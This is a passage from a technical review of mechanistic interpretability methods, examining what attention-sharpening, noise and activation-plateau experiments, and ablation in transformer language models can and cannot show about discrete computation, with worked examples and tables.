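If δ is fixed, this bound shrinks towards zero as n grows. The rest of the proof shows that δ can't grow with the length of the input. A finite vocabulary has only finitely many input vectors, MLPs are continuous, and attention takes averages, so the vectors at every layer stay bounded, and therefore so do the scores. The proof doesn't apply to heads that see only a fixed window of tokens, or to temperatures that fall as the input gets longer.

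On a code file of about 4,000 tokens, Veličković and colleagues measured an average spread of 5.7 across the heads of Gemma 2B, with a maximum of 14.8. By the formula for w above, a head with the average spread could give one of 4,000 tokens a weight of at most 0.07, even if every other token had the lowest score. The head with the largest spread could give one token more than 0.99. So the typical head can't pick out a single token from the whole file, though a few heads could.

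To see how dilution affects accuracy, the team trained a small network with one attention head to report a feature of the largest item in a set. They trained it on sets of up to 16 items and tested it on sets of up to 16,384. They also tested the same trained network with an "adaptive temperature", which sharpens attention more when the weights are more spread out.

They derived the rule for this temperature from inputs on which the largest item did not get the highest score. They found the temperature that made the right answer most probable for each input, then fitted a curve that predicts this temperature from the entropy of the attention weights. An even spread over n positions has an entropy of the natural logarithm of n, because the entropy isn't rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An entropy of 1 gives a temperature of about 0.79, and an entropy of 3 gives about 0.44. The rule never raises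 the temperature above 1.

| Items in the set | Normal softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 512 | 70.1% | 72.5% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

These averages over ten training runs show a real but small gain. The network's accuracy fell by 45 percentage points between 16 and 1,024 items, and sharpening recovered 4 of them. A better sharpening rule might recover more. Still, dilution may not be the main reason for the errors, because larger sets are also harder to rank. If the items are random numbers between 0 and 1, the average difference between the largest and the second largest is about 0.06 for 16 items and 0.001 for 1,024. With 1,024 items, a slight error in the scores is therefore enough to put the wrong item first.

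This is also why setting the temperature to zero can lower accuracy. Suppose the right item has a score of 4.9 and a wrong one has 5. At t = 1 the right item gets nearly as much weight as the wrong one, and later layers may still recover the answer from the mixture. At t = 0 the right item gets no weight. Veličković and colleagues argue that such misrankings are likely in heads that have learned to be sharp, because sharpness requires large query and key weights, which encourage overfitting. So if accuracy drops at t = 0, that doesn't show that a head's function is to average.

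The rule helped this small network, but it did not help when the team applied it at test time to Gemma 2B models that they had fine-tuned on CLRS-Text. In this benchmark, models carry out thirty standard algorithms, such as sorting. The inputs contain decimal numbers, and one number often takes several tokens. A head that reads a number may need to attend to all of its tokens, but the rule came from a task with one token per item and pushes attention towards a single token. Fitting a new rule would have required knowing which of Gemma's many heads matter and what each one does.

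Applying the same rule during both fine-tuning and testing raised accuracy on nearly all thirty algorithms. This shows that a network can learn to use sharper attention, but it gives little evidence about how the original network worked, because fine-tuning changed the weights.

### When soft attention can imitate hard attention

Under some conditions, a transformer with softmax attention can do everything that one with hard attention does. In *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention*, Yang, Strobl and colleagues (2026) keep the weights of a transformer designed for hard attention and ask how low the temperature must be for softmax to give nearly the same output. The answer depends on the gap γ. A head has gap γ if every score below the maximum is at least γ below it.

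For one head, the condition follows from the softmax formula. Each position below the maximum gets at most exp(−γ/t) times the weight of the top position, so all of them together get less than n · exp(−γ/t). This stays below a chosen error ε if

t ≤ γ / ln(n/ε)

With 1,000 positions, a gap of 1 and an allowed error of 0.01, the temperature must be at most 0.087. If the gap is 0.1, the limit falls to 0.0087.

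Several layers complicate this, because an error in one layer changes the scores in the next. If the input to a layer has an error of e, Yang and colleagues bound the error of its output by

K · x · (n · exp(−γ/t) + x · e/t)

where K is a constant and x is the largest entry in the network's input vectors (or 1, if that is larger). Lowering the temperature shrinks the first term but increases the second, because sharper attention amplifies small differences in the scores. They prove that a low enough temperature still works for the whole network, with 1/t growing no faster than (1/γ) · log(n · x/γ). The bound nevertheless allows for a deep network in which moderate sharpening makes the output worse even though every head would select the right item at a low enough temperature.

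In one of their constructions, the same head behaves very differently at two temperatures. The head has to find the most recent position that meets some condition, such as the latest instruction to store a value. Every qualifying position j gets a score of 6 · (1 + j/2n), so later positions score slightly higher. With n = 512, the scores of neighbouring qualifying positions differ by only 0.006, so at t = 1 the head gives them almost equal weight. If many positions qualify, it spreads its attention over many of them, although the latest can get up to about 20 times the weight of the earliest. At t = 1/512, the difference between neighbours' scores becomes 3, and the latest position gets a weight of at least 0.95.

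At t = 1, an observer would probably describe this head as a soft average, although its scores rank the positions exactly as the discrete algorithm requires. The temperature is also meaningful only relative to the scale of the weights, since multiplying the query matrix by 512 and leaving t at 1 gives the same head as keeping the original weights and setting t to 1/512.

### Equal temperatures are not equal disturbances

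The gap alone gives a cautious limit, since it treats every competitor as if it were as close as the nearest one. Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, use the number of competitors at each distance from the top score. If N(g) is the number of positions within g of the top score, counting the top position itself, their critical scale is

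1/t* = the largest value of ln N(g) / g over all g > 0

As inputs get longer, attention provably concentrates on one position if the temperature t is far below a threshold t*, and provably fails to separate the top two positions if t is far above it.

In the earlier example, 1,023 positions score 5 below the leader, so 1/t* = ln(1,024)/5 = 1.39 and t* is 0.72. At that temperature the leader's weight is about 0.5, compared with 0.13 at t = 1 and 0.96 at t = 0.5. If one of the other positions moves to within 0.1 of the leader, the largest ratio becomes ln(2)/0.1 = 6.9 and t* drops to 0.14. Sharpening the head into a selection then requires a temperature about five times lower.

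Engineers rescale attention scores for long inputs, usually by some power of log n, where n is the input length, but earlier papers give different powers. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) traces part of this difference to assumptions about the scores. Assuming the scores follow a bell curve gives the square root of log n, while a geometric model of the tokens gives log n. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) finds that the critical temperature depends on the keys closest to the query rather than on global features of the context.

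Hayase and Karakida tested different powers at inference time on Qwen-7B-Chat, which was trained on inputs of up to 8,192 tokens. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, was lowest at a power of about 2.5 for inputs of 16,384 tokens and 2 for 32,768. Qwen's default is 1. For a GPT model with 124 million parameters that learned its own scaling during training, the best-fitting power was between 0.35 and 0.46. Predictions based only on counts of competitors in the attention scores were 1.7 to 2.3 for Qwen and 0.5 to 0.7 for the small model. The predictions didn't match exactly, but they were on the correct side of 1 for both models.

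A test that sets every head to a temperature of 0.5 therefore disturbs some heads much more than others, because 0.5 may be well below one head's critical point and far above another's. Comparing heads at the same multiple of t* would be fairer, but this isn't possible for all of them. In 7% to 9% of the attention patterns from Qwen, at least two positions tied exactly for the top score, though rounding may have produced some of these ties. No amount of sharpening can reduce such a pattern to a single position.

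### Sharp attention can pick the wrong item

A one-bit memory task separates dilution from misranking more clearly. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2023) uses strings of instructions to write, ignore or read, each followed by a bit. After a read instruction, the model must output the bit that followed the most recent write. For "write 0, ignore 1, ignore 1, read", the answer is 0. One attention head could solve this by putting all its weight on the latest write.

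Liu and colleagues trained transformers on strings of 512 symbols in which 80% of the instructions were "ignore". The models appeared to perform the task perfectly on new strings of the same kind. But they made occasional errors both on strings with 98% ignore instructions, where writes are far apart, and on strings with 10%, where writes are close together. A small recurrent network, which updates a memory at each step, made no errors on either in any of its 100 training runs.

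Dilution could explain some of the errors, particularly on strings where the relevant write is far back. To reduce dilution, the team penalized diffuse attention during training. This cut errors by about a factor of ten, but some remained. Across 10,625 transformers, only training on the rare kinds of string nearly eliminated the errors, and even then only 6 of 25 runs had no detected errors.

The sharpened models also failed in a new way. In one small example, a head attended firmly to the first write in the string when it should have attended to a later one. The paper proves for a simplified one-layer model that even hard attention selects the wrong position unless the weights satisfy an exact condition. These heads behave discretely and would look very robust in a sharpening test, but they don't carry out a procedure that works on every input. The result shows that attention can be sharp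 without selecting the correct position, but it doesn't measure what inference-time sharpening would do to an ordinary model, because the team sharpened attention through training.

### Attention temperature in language models

In language models, researchers usually change the temperature of all attention heads at once. Yu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Thermometer of Thoughts* with four reasoning models of 0.6 to 1.8 billion parameters. In Qwen3-1.7B, temperatures between 0.9 and 1.1 had almost no effect on the quality of the output, as graded by another language model, and temperatures between 0.8 and 1.3 had a limited effect. Below 0.5 or above 1.7, the model often wrote reasoning unrelated to the question.

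If a model still works when t is between 0.9 and 1.1, that is very weak evidence about mechanism, because the disturbance is so small that we would expect neither a selecting head nor an averaging head to fail. A head whose top item outscores 15 competitors by 5 gives that item a weight of 0.95 at t = 0.9 and 0.86 at t = 1.1. For the head with scores of 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, no weight changes by more than 0.01.

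The breakdown at 0.5 is more informative, because halving the temperature should do little damage if every important head selects the right item by a wide margin. So at least some heads must depend on weights that are not fully concentrated, give the wrong item the most weight, or feed later layers that can't handle the change. The breakdown above 1.7 is expected if other heads need concentrated weights. A model can easily contain both kinds of head, so asking whether "the model" selects or averages may be the wrong question.

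Within the safe range, Yu and colleagues found that the best attention temperature depended on the difficulty of the problem. On MATH-500, lower temperatures gave shorter answers to easy problems, and higher ones gave longer answers and better accuracy on hard problems. Raising the attention temperature also led to more passages in which the model reconsidered or tried another approach. Raising the sampling temperature showed no such trend, which suggests that the effect of attention temperature differs from that of choosing tokens more randomly.

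They sampled ten solutions at each of eleven attention temperatures from 0.9 to 1.1 to get more varied answers. For comparison, they did the same with eleven sampling temperatures. The scores below are the chance that at least one of ten solutions from Qwen3-1.7B is right.

| Test | Fixed settings | Varied sampling temperature | Varied attention temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.1% | 92.8% | 93.5% |
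| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.9% | 51.2% | 50.0% |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 51.4% | 56.3% | 53.5% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 68.3% | 72.6% | 78.1% |

Varying the attention temperature beat the fixed settings on every test, but varying the sampling temperature did better on both AIME tests. The gains show that varying the attention temperature produces useful variety, but they don't establish the paper's proposal that flatter attention makes the model "integrate" more information. Longer answers with more second attempts could also raise accuracy.

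In the same paper, choosing a random temperature between 0.9 and 1.1 for each layer lowered the chance of success by 2.37% on average, and choosing one for each head lowered it further. Every temperature was within the range that was harmless when all heads shared the same value, so the damage must come from how the heads' outputs combine. This is consistent with later layers depending on a certain balance between those outputs.

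*The First Drop of Ink* (2026) gives a similar explanation for a failed attempt at sharpening. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had to answer questions from a long context that included misleading passages. In the paper's analysis, the passage with the answer gets the highest attention scores, but the misleading ones take much of the weight. Lowering the attention temperature should therefore have helped, but it did not fix the problem. The paper's explanation is that the model had learned to work at a temperature of 1. If a head normally gives the right item a weight of 0.6, sharpening it to 1 makes that item's contribution two-thirds larger, so later layers receive an unfamiliar input even though the head has selected the right item.

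Sharpening can also be harmless because accuracy doesn't depend much on the head. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) forced individual heads in the translation model EuroLLM 1.7B to put a weight of 0.99 on particular related words. Many heads already had high attention on these words, and forcing it higher did not improve accuracy. When the researchers varied the weight for two such heads from 0.01 to 0.99, accuracy didn't fall significantly even at the low end. Sharpening alone would not have shown whether these two heads were unimportant or already sharp enough.

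Other heads may look sharp because they have no relevant token to attend to. Softmax weights must add up to one, so, as *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) points out, such a head still has to attend to irrelevant tokens. If it puts nearly all its weight on one of them, such as the first token in the text, sharpening barely changes its output. This resembles the selection of a relevant token, but the head may be contributing almost nothing.

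A useful control is to replace a head's attention weights with its average pattern over many texts. If performance doesn't change, the head wasn't selecting anything that depended on the text. *When Can Attention Heads Be Statically Defined?* (2026) made this replacement in a small language model and then continued training. For two sets of heads, the replacement raised the final perplexity by less than 1%. However, the immediate effect of replacing one head did not reliably predict the final increase in perplexity from replacing many, so a researcher can't test heads one at a time and conclude that all of them can be replaced.

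Each result of a sharpening test therefore has several possible explanations, and separating them takes a second measurement.

| Effect of sharpening | Possible explanations | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | The head already selects one item by a wide margin | Whether the selected item changes correctly with the input |
| Harmless | The head averages equally over tied positions | How many positions share the weight |
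| Harmless | The head puts its weight on an idle token, or later layers ignore its output | Whether a fixed average pattern works just as well |
| Helpful | The right item has the top score, but many competitors dilute its weight | Whether the benefit grows with the length of the input |
| Helpful | The change affects the length or variety of the model's answers | Whether the benefit remains when answers are equally long and varied |
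| Harmful | The head computes an unequal average, or needs several tokens for one item | Whether the original weights follow a pattern that the task requires |
| Harmful | The wrong item has the top score | How the right item ranks before sharpening |
| Harmful | Later layers are tuned to soft averages | Whether shrinking the head's output to its former length restores performance |

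## Does surviving small noise mean that a network holds discrete states?

Adding noise to a network's internal values seems to test directly for discrete states. If the network pulls each value back to a standard setting, small noise should disappear within a few steps, while noise large enough to push a value towards another setting should change the output abruptly. Researchers therefore often infer discrete states when the output stays flat under small noise and changes suddenly as the noise grows. This reasoning is sound for digital circuits, because engineers design them to behave this way.

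### Restoring logic

John von Neumann worked out the theory in *Probabilistic Logics*, lectures from 1952 that appeared in print in 1956. The problem was how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. Suppose a one-bit memory copies itself every cycle and makes an error with probability ε. The probability that it still holds the right bit after s cycles is

1/2 + 1/2 · (1 − 2ε)^s

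With an error rate of 1%, this drops to 57% after 100 cycles, which is barely better than a coin toss.

Von Neumann's solution carries each signal on a bundle of many wires. The bundle counts as "on" if nearly all its wires are active and "off" if nearly none are. Logical operations on bundles can add the errors of their inputs together, so the machine also needs a component that does no logic and only cleans up the signal. This "restoring organ" sends the wires in random groups of three through majority gates. If a fraction a of the wires is active, the fraction afterwards is about

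a → 3a² − 2a³

A bundle that has fallen from 1 to 0.8 goes to 0.90, then 0.97, then 0.997. One that has fallen to 0.45 goes to 0.43, then 0.39, and eventually to 0. A small disturbance almost disappears after a few rounds, but one that crosses the midpoint eventually flips the bit.

### The same curve without discrete states

Accuracy can stay flat and then fall as noise increases, even in a network that does not restore perturbed values to discrete states. Suppose a network adds up weighted evidence and answers "yes" if the total is above zero. On one input the total is 4, so the margin is 4. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the total makes the answer wrong whenever the noise is below −4.

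| Standard deviation of the noise | Wrong answers | Average change in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.003% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 16% | 3.2 |
| 8 | 31% | 6.4 |

The total is a graded quantity, and nothing restores it after noise changes it. Each doubling of the noise doubles the average change in the total, even at the levels where accuracy hardly moves. The network looks immune to noise in the first row and fragile in the last only because small changes in the total stay within the margin and larger ones often exceed it. A bag of heuristics whose votes add up to a wide margin would produce the same accuracy curve.

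A noise test for discrete states therefore needs a continuous measure, such as the difference between the logits of the right answer and its nearest competitor. In this example, the logit difference would change at every noise level, whereas in a restoring network it would stay almost constant until the noise became large. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) draws a similar distinction for vision-language models, between stable answers and stable internal representations.

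Some continuous measures can still mislead, including a common one, KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens with a logit difference of 4, and a disturbance lowers that difference in proportion to its own size. Reductions of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give KL divergences of 0.01, 0.07, 0.6 and 3.9. On a graph this looks like a plateau followed by a steep rise, although the logit difference fell linearly.

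In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) found that KL divergence tends to obscure the shape of plateaus. They preferred to measure the straight-line distance between the final-layer residual streams with and without the disturbance. In a network that responded linearly, this distance would grow in proportion to the disturbance from the start, so a flat stretch in it is more informative than one in KL divergence.

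### Activation plateaus in GPT-2

In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) applied this kind of test to a language model, GPT-2 Small. They ran it on ten-token pieces of web text and perturbed the residual stream at the last token, just after the first layer. In one version, they rotated the stream vector towards a random target, keeping its length fixed, and measured how much the model's output changed as the angle grew.

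They started from either real activations, produced by running the model on text, or random vectors drawn from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance. The entries of the random vectors therefore varied and correlated with one another as much as those of real activations. The KL divergence barely changed around real activations until the angle reached about 40°, but it rose immediately around random vectors.

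This flat region is an activation plateau. KL divergence can't explain the contrast between the two kinds of starting vector, because it makes any response look flat at first. However, the random vectors are off-distribution states, which the network doesn't reach on natural inputs. Heimersheim and Mendel caution that the result may show only that GPT-2 behaves strangely in such states.

Giglemiani and colleagues tried to build more realistic states. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They combined directions with suitable frequencies and overlaps to make synthetic activations, which resembled real ones in one test. Turning a real activation towards a synthetic one changed the output about as early as turning it towards another real one. But the plateaus around the synthetic activations were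 weaker than those around real ones, so the plateaus must depend on some structure in real activations that the construction missed.

### Choosing the noise

The length of a noise vector is a poor measure of how strongly it disturbs a network, because later layers respond much more to some directions than to others. Isotropic noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so it spreads evenly over all the dimensions of the stream, whereas real activations vary much more in some directions than in others. Suppose the stream has 100 dimensions and only four of them affect later layers. Isotropic noise of length 10 then has a length of about 2 within those four. Noise of the same length that follows the natural variation of the activations might have half its squared length there, or a length of about 7.

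Heimersheim and Mendel found that GPT-2 was much less sensitive to perturbations in isotropic directions than in covariance-matched ones, so they used covariance-matched directions in their other experiments. A network can therefore look robust because most of the noise is in directions that have little effect on it.

Matching the covariance didn't remove every problem. In a second experiment, Heimersheim and Mendel found that turning a real activation towards another real activation ended the plateau sooner than turning it towards a random vector. They took this as evidence that the network is especially sensitive along directions that represent properties of the input, called features.

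Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, later found a flaw in the comparison. The direction from a base activation to a target is target − base, so moving along it also subtracts part of the original activation. They instead used the difference between two other activations and repeated the measurement on about two million tokens. The difference between real and covariance-matched random directions nearly disappeared, and Heimersheim added a note to the original post expressing less confidence in the earlier result. The plateau experiment also used directions that contained the base activation, but it did so for both real and random starting points, so the flaw matters less for that experiment.

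| Noise direction | What it matches | Remaining problem |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Length only | Much of it falls where activations rarely vary |
| Towards a covariance-matched random activation | Natural variation | Removes part of the original state |
| Difference of two covariance-matched random activations | Natural variation, without removing the original | Real activations cluster more than a normal distribution |
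| Difference of two other real activations | Real differences between inputs | Mixes many features at once |

### Stable regions

A path between two real activations avoids some of these difficulties, because the network certainly responds to the whole change from one end to the other. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, ran the model on a prompt A and replaced the stream vector at the last token, after the first layer, with a blend of the vectors from prompts A and B:

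A + α · (B − A)

They increased α from 0 to 1 and measured how far the final stream had moved from its value at α = 0. For "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same text with "in" in place of "very", the final stream barely moved at first, then jumped, then barely moved again. They call the parts where it barely moved stable regions.

They repeated this for 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jump was sharper in larger models and with more training. In models with random weights, the response was close to linear. These models have the same softmax, normalisation and number of layers as trained ones, so the architecture alone doesn't produce the plateaus, but training could still produce them through any of those parts.

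The regions are also much larger than the pieces that individual neurons divide the space into. In Qwen2-0.5B, a path between dissimilar prompts usually crossed one visible boundary, while hundreds or thousands of units in the last MLP changed sign. Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

Between two similar prompts, "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", however, the output of the smallest Qwen2 model changed almost in proportion to α. Janiak and colleagues conclude that both states lie in the same region. If so, small differences within a region still affect the output, whereas a restoring circuit would remove them. A stable region in this sense is a range of states with similar outputs, and the network may still use graded information inside it.

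### What else could produce a plateau?

A softmax can produce a plateau inside an attention head. If one of two positions scores 8 higher than the other, it gets a weight of 0.9997. Lowering the lead to 4 leaves a weight of 0.98, but lowering it to −4 leaves only 0.02. As the lead falls, the head's output is nearly flat, then changes quickly, then is nearly flat again. The scores vary continuously, and a later layer that read them from the stream would be affected by every small disturbance.

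Researchers tested this possibility in GPT-2 Large by blending two activations and fixing some of the later outputs at their average over the whole path from one activation to the other. Fixing the attention outputs had little effect on the plateaus, while fixing the MLP outputs removed them. Attention saturation therefore isn't the main cause of the plateaus in that model. The plateaus also became flatter with each additional layer between the disturbance and the measurement, as expected if many layers each make a small correction. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice et al., 2026) also attributes error correction in newer models mainly to the MLPs.

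Normalisation can hide noise in another way, because the effect of noise depends on its length relative to the stream. Vectors of different lengths can therefore seem to differ in robustness, which is why many of these experiments rotate the vector at constant length. The stream also tends to grow across layers. If it grows from length 50 to 500 while a disturbance stays at 5, the disturbance falls from 10% of the stream's length to 1%, even though the network has not corrected it. Recording the absolute distance as well as the angle shows whether this has happened.

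A version of GPT-2 Large fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm gave almost the same plateaus as the original, so LayerNorm probably isn't essential to them. But fine-tuning could have moved LayerNorm's function into other parts of the network, so LayerNorm may still contribute to the plateaus in the original.

A plateau could also appear because later layers ignore the disturbed direction. The residual stream is a sum, so noise stays in it unless some component writes a vector that cancels it. Measuring how much of the original disturbance remains in the late stream, alongside the change in the logits, can therefore distinguish ignored noise from erased noise. Increasing the disturbance also helps, since a direction that later layers ignore completely should never produce a jump. In Janiak and colleagues' paths for dissimilar prompts, the same direction produces little change near either end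 and a large change in the middle, so later layers do not ignore it completely.

### Error correction for overlapping features

The most developed explanation of plateaus involves superposition, the storage of more features than the stream has dimensions. The stream can't have more mutually perpendicular directions than dimensions, so some features' directions must overlap. Suppose the directions for "French" and "legal text" have a cosine similarity of 0.1. On an English legal text, a readout for "French" then gives 0.1 instead of 0. With many features active, such errors add up, and each layer passes them on to the next.

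*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a network can compute with such features. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and only a few are active at a time. With error-correcting layers, which do the same job as von Neumann's restoring organ, a deep network with d neurons per layer can imitate a logical circuit roughly d^1.5 wide.

Two ReLU neurons are enough for a simple version. If x is the noisy readout of a feature, they can compute

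2 · ReLU(x − 0.25) − 2 · ReLU(x − 0.75)

This gives exactly 0 for any x up to 0.25 and exactly 1 for any x of at least 0.75, so a readout of 0.1, for example, returns to 0. Random noise usually spreads thinly over many features and leaves each one within its safe range, so a plateau appears. The same amount of noise concentrated on a single feature could push it past 0.25.

This implies that a disturbance along one feature should break the plateau at a shorter length than one split between two features, which wouldn't follow from a general learned insensitivity to noise. With a threshold of 0.25, a disturbance along one feature breaks the plateau at a length of 0.25. One split evenly between two features has to reach a length of about 0.35 before either component reaches 0.25.

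### Testing pure and mixed directions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this prediction in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. In most of their experiments, they disturbed the residual stream of Gemma-2-9B after an early layer and measured how far this moved the stream at the second-to-last layer, taking the median over 30 short prompts.

They first built 33 contrastive directions that might correspond to features, covering concepts, natural languages and programming languages. For gender, they averaged the difference in activations over at least 30 pairs of sentences such as "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then formed 318 pairs of directions with little overlap. For each pair, they rotated the activation towards one direction, then the other, then a range of mixtures of the two, and recorded the angle at which the response crossed a threshold.

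They fitted the results with a curve:

(a / A)^p + (b / B)^p = 1

A and B are the sizes of the disturbances that just break the plateau along each direction alone, and a and b are the sizes of the two parts of a mixed disturbance that just breaks it. If p = 2, the curve is an ellipse, and pure directions have no advantage over mixtures. As p grows, the curve approaches a rectangle, the shape it would have if each direction had an independent threshold.

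When p = 2, a network can treat only a limited number of directions as special, because a single square matrix describes the response in every direction. That matrix has at most as many separate axes as the stream has dimensions, which is too few for features in superposition. This limit does not apply when p is greater than 2.

| Type of direction | Average p | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
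| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Most active SAE directions | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| MELBO (chosen to have a large effect on later layers) | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Differences between randomly paired texts | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Directions of greatest natural variation | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Isotropic random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The randomly paired texts are the most useful control, because they keep the averaging and natural variation of the contrastive directions but remove the shared concept. The result for contrastive directions also held in Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Aya-Expanse-8B and Yi-1.5-9B, and when the threshold was halved or doubled. Turning the contrastive directions gradually towards random ones lowered p from about 2.4 to 2.

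The effect is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, the formula implies that an even mixture must be 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as large as a pure disturbance to break the plateau. At p = 2.3, the median for contrastive directions, the mixture must be only 5% larger, compared with 41% if the thresholds were fully independent.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the true value of p is probably higher, because contrastive directions only approximate the model's features. They checked this in a small artificial network with known features, where p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions and between 2.3 and 2.6 for directions with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 to them. They don't rely much on the exact numbers, because the artificial network has only two layers and an unusual nonlinearity.

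A value above 2 doesn't imply discrete states either. The smooth function a⁴ + b⁴ has p = 4, but it has no threshold and doesn't return disturbed values to fixed levels. The exponent describes which combinations of disturbances produce the same response, so a high value is evidence that these directions have a special role, but not that the network restores values. In preliminary work, searching for directions with a high p also found some that did not otherwise behave like features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mention two other explanations for plateaus. The network may have learned general robustness in training, or a mechanism may move disturbed states back towards the natural range without acting on particular feature directions.

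### Do disturbed states return?

To show restoration, an experiment has to track whether the disturbance shrinks. Finlayson and colleagues come closer to this in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B. They turned an activation through a full circle at constant length, passed every point on the circle through one or more layers, and measured the output vector's length and how fast it moved as the input turned. Where the output moves slowly, the layers bring nearby states closer together relative to the rest of the circle.

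Real activations and covariance-matched random ones both lay in regions where the output moved slowly, so this measure alone didn't distinguish them. They differed on circles passing through two activations. The output usually moved quickly somewhere between two real activations, which suggests that the layers push the two states apart, while two random activations generally shared a single slow region. These results suggest that the stream contains a great many separate regions, far more than the handful of settings in a simple state machine.

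The lengths of the vectors provide evidence of correction. Real activations usually grow a little in each layer, while synthetic ones shrink at many layers. To shrink a vector, a layer has to add another that points partly against it, which is unlikely by chance in a space with thousands of dimensions. After several more layers, the synthetic activations grow at nearly the normal rate, which Finlayson and colleagues interpret as a gradual return to natural regions.

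A perturbed network may return to a natural-looking state that differs from its original one. A digital circuit that turned a noisy 1 into a clean 0 would produce a normal signal but the wrong bit. Similarly, a perturbed language model could settle into a state that produces fluent text with a different meaning. In Llama 3 8B Instruct, moving the activation at a single token into a region associated with refusal made the model refuse a harmless request.

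Noise can also leave traces that later layers can use. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (2026) reports that models given two copies of a sentence could identify which copy had had its internal values disturbed. They may have done so by detecting that the disturbed tokens seemed less probable, but even then the noise had a detectable effect. A model could therefore keep giving the same answer to an ordinary question while carrying information about the disturbance.

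### Are the states in the network or in the description?

A similar dispute arose over the finite-state machines that researchers extracted from recurrent networks in the early 1990s. They trained the networks on simple formal languages, grouped nearby internal states into regions, and recorded the transitions between regions. Some concluded that each network was running the machine extracted from it.

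In *Fool's Gold*, Kolen argued that this method can find a machine where there is none. In the theory of computation, two states are the same only if they give the same outputs for every possible future input. Two points can be very close in a network's state space and still fail this test. In Kolen's example, a network with three state units was started from 1,000 points within a ball of radius 0.01. All the points gave the same output after one step, and they still agreed after ten. After 17 steps they were split between two outputs, and by 50 steps they had spread throughout the range of states that the network visits.

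The rule that doubles x and keeps only the part after the decimal point behaves the same way. Starting points of 0.300 and 0.301 differ by 0.001, and the gap doubles at every step until it reaches about 0.5 after nine steps. However finely the space is divided into regions, nearby points like these end up in different ones. If an observer assigns both starting points to one region, the next state will appear random, even though the rule is deterministic.

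Kolen's other objection is that the choice of regions can change the kind of machine an observer finds. For example, a wheel with a dot on it might turn 10° between measurements. An observer who records whether the dot is on the right or the left gets 18 r's followed by 18 l's, over and over. With three equal regions labelled r, c and l, the same wheel gives 12 r's, 12 c's and 12 l's.

Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, apply this to wheels turning at many speeds. The apparent complexity changes with the number of regions, even though the wheels stay the same. With two regions, each sequence is n r's followed by about n l's, and a machine with a simple stack for memory can recognise this language. With three regions, each sequence has three runs of about the same length, which no machine with a single stack can check.

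Counting stable regions has the same problem. Suppose a network's output equals its input for every input between 0 and 1. If an observer treats outputs within 0.1 of each other as equivalent, the range divides into about ten regions, and with a tolerance of 0.5 it divides into two. Neither number describes anything discrete in the network. Janiak and colleagues partly avoid this problem by measuring the steepness of the response, which shows whether there is a sharp boundary without requiring a choice of tolerance. The network in this example has the same slope everywhere, so it has no sharp boundary.

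The objection still allows for recurrent networks that hold discrete states. Das and Mozer built one that groups its states as it learns. It treats each internal state as a noisy copy of one of a finite set and is designed to recover the original, so the regions are part of the computation and would exist without an observer. Wiles, Blair and Bodén argue in *Representation Beyond Finite States* that recurrent networks can reliably represent the states of a finite-state machine as regions, but can also learn languages that no such machine can process.

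Kolen's definition of a state suggests a stricter test for transformers. A researcher can disturb an activation within a supposed region, run the model on many different continuations of the text, and check whether the disturbance changes the later outputs. In their GPT-2 experiments, Heimersheim and Mendel measured the output only at the disturbed token. Later tokens can attend to that position at every layer, including layers where the disturbance had not yet faded. A plateau at one token therefore doesn't establish that the original and disturbed activations are equivalent for the rest of the text.

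## What does removing a component show?

Ablation goes further than adding noise, because it replaces a component's output entirely. Researchers call this removing the component, but later layers still have to read some number in its place, even if that number is zero. An ablation therefore compares two networks that differ in one value:

effect of ablation = loss with the value replaced − loss of the intact network

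The result depends on the replacement as well as on the component.

### A component that carries no information

A hypothetical network answers "yes" if x + c is greater than 5. The evidence x is +2 when the right answer is yes and −2 when it is no. The value c is the output of a component. It averages 5 but varies between 4 and 6 for reasons unrelated to the question. The total is between 6 and 8 for yes and between 2 and 4 for no, so the network is always right.

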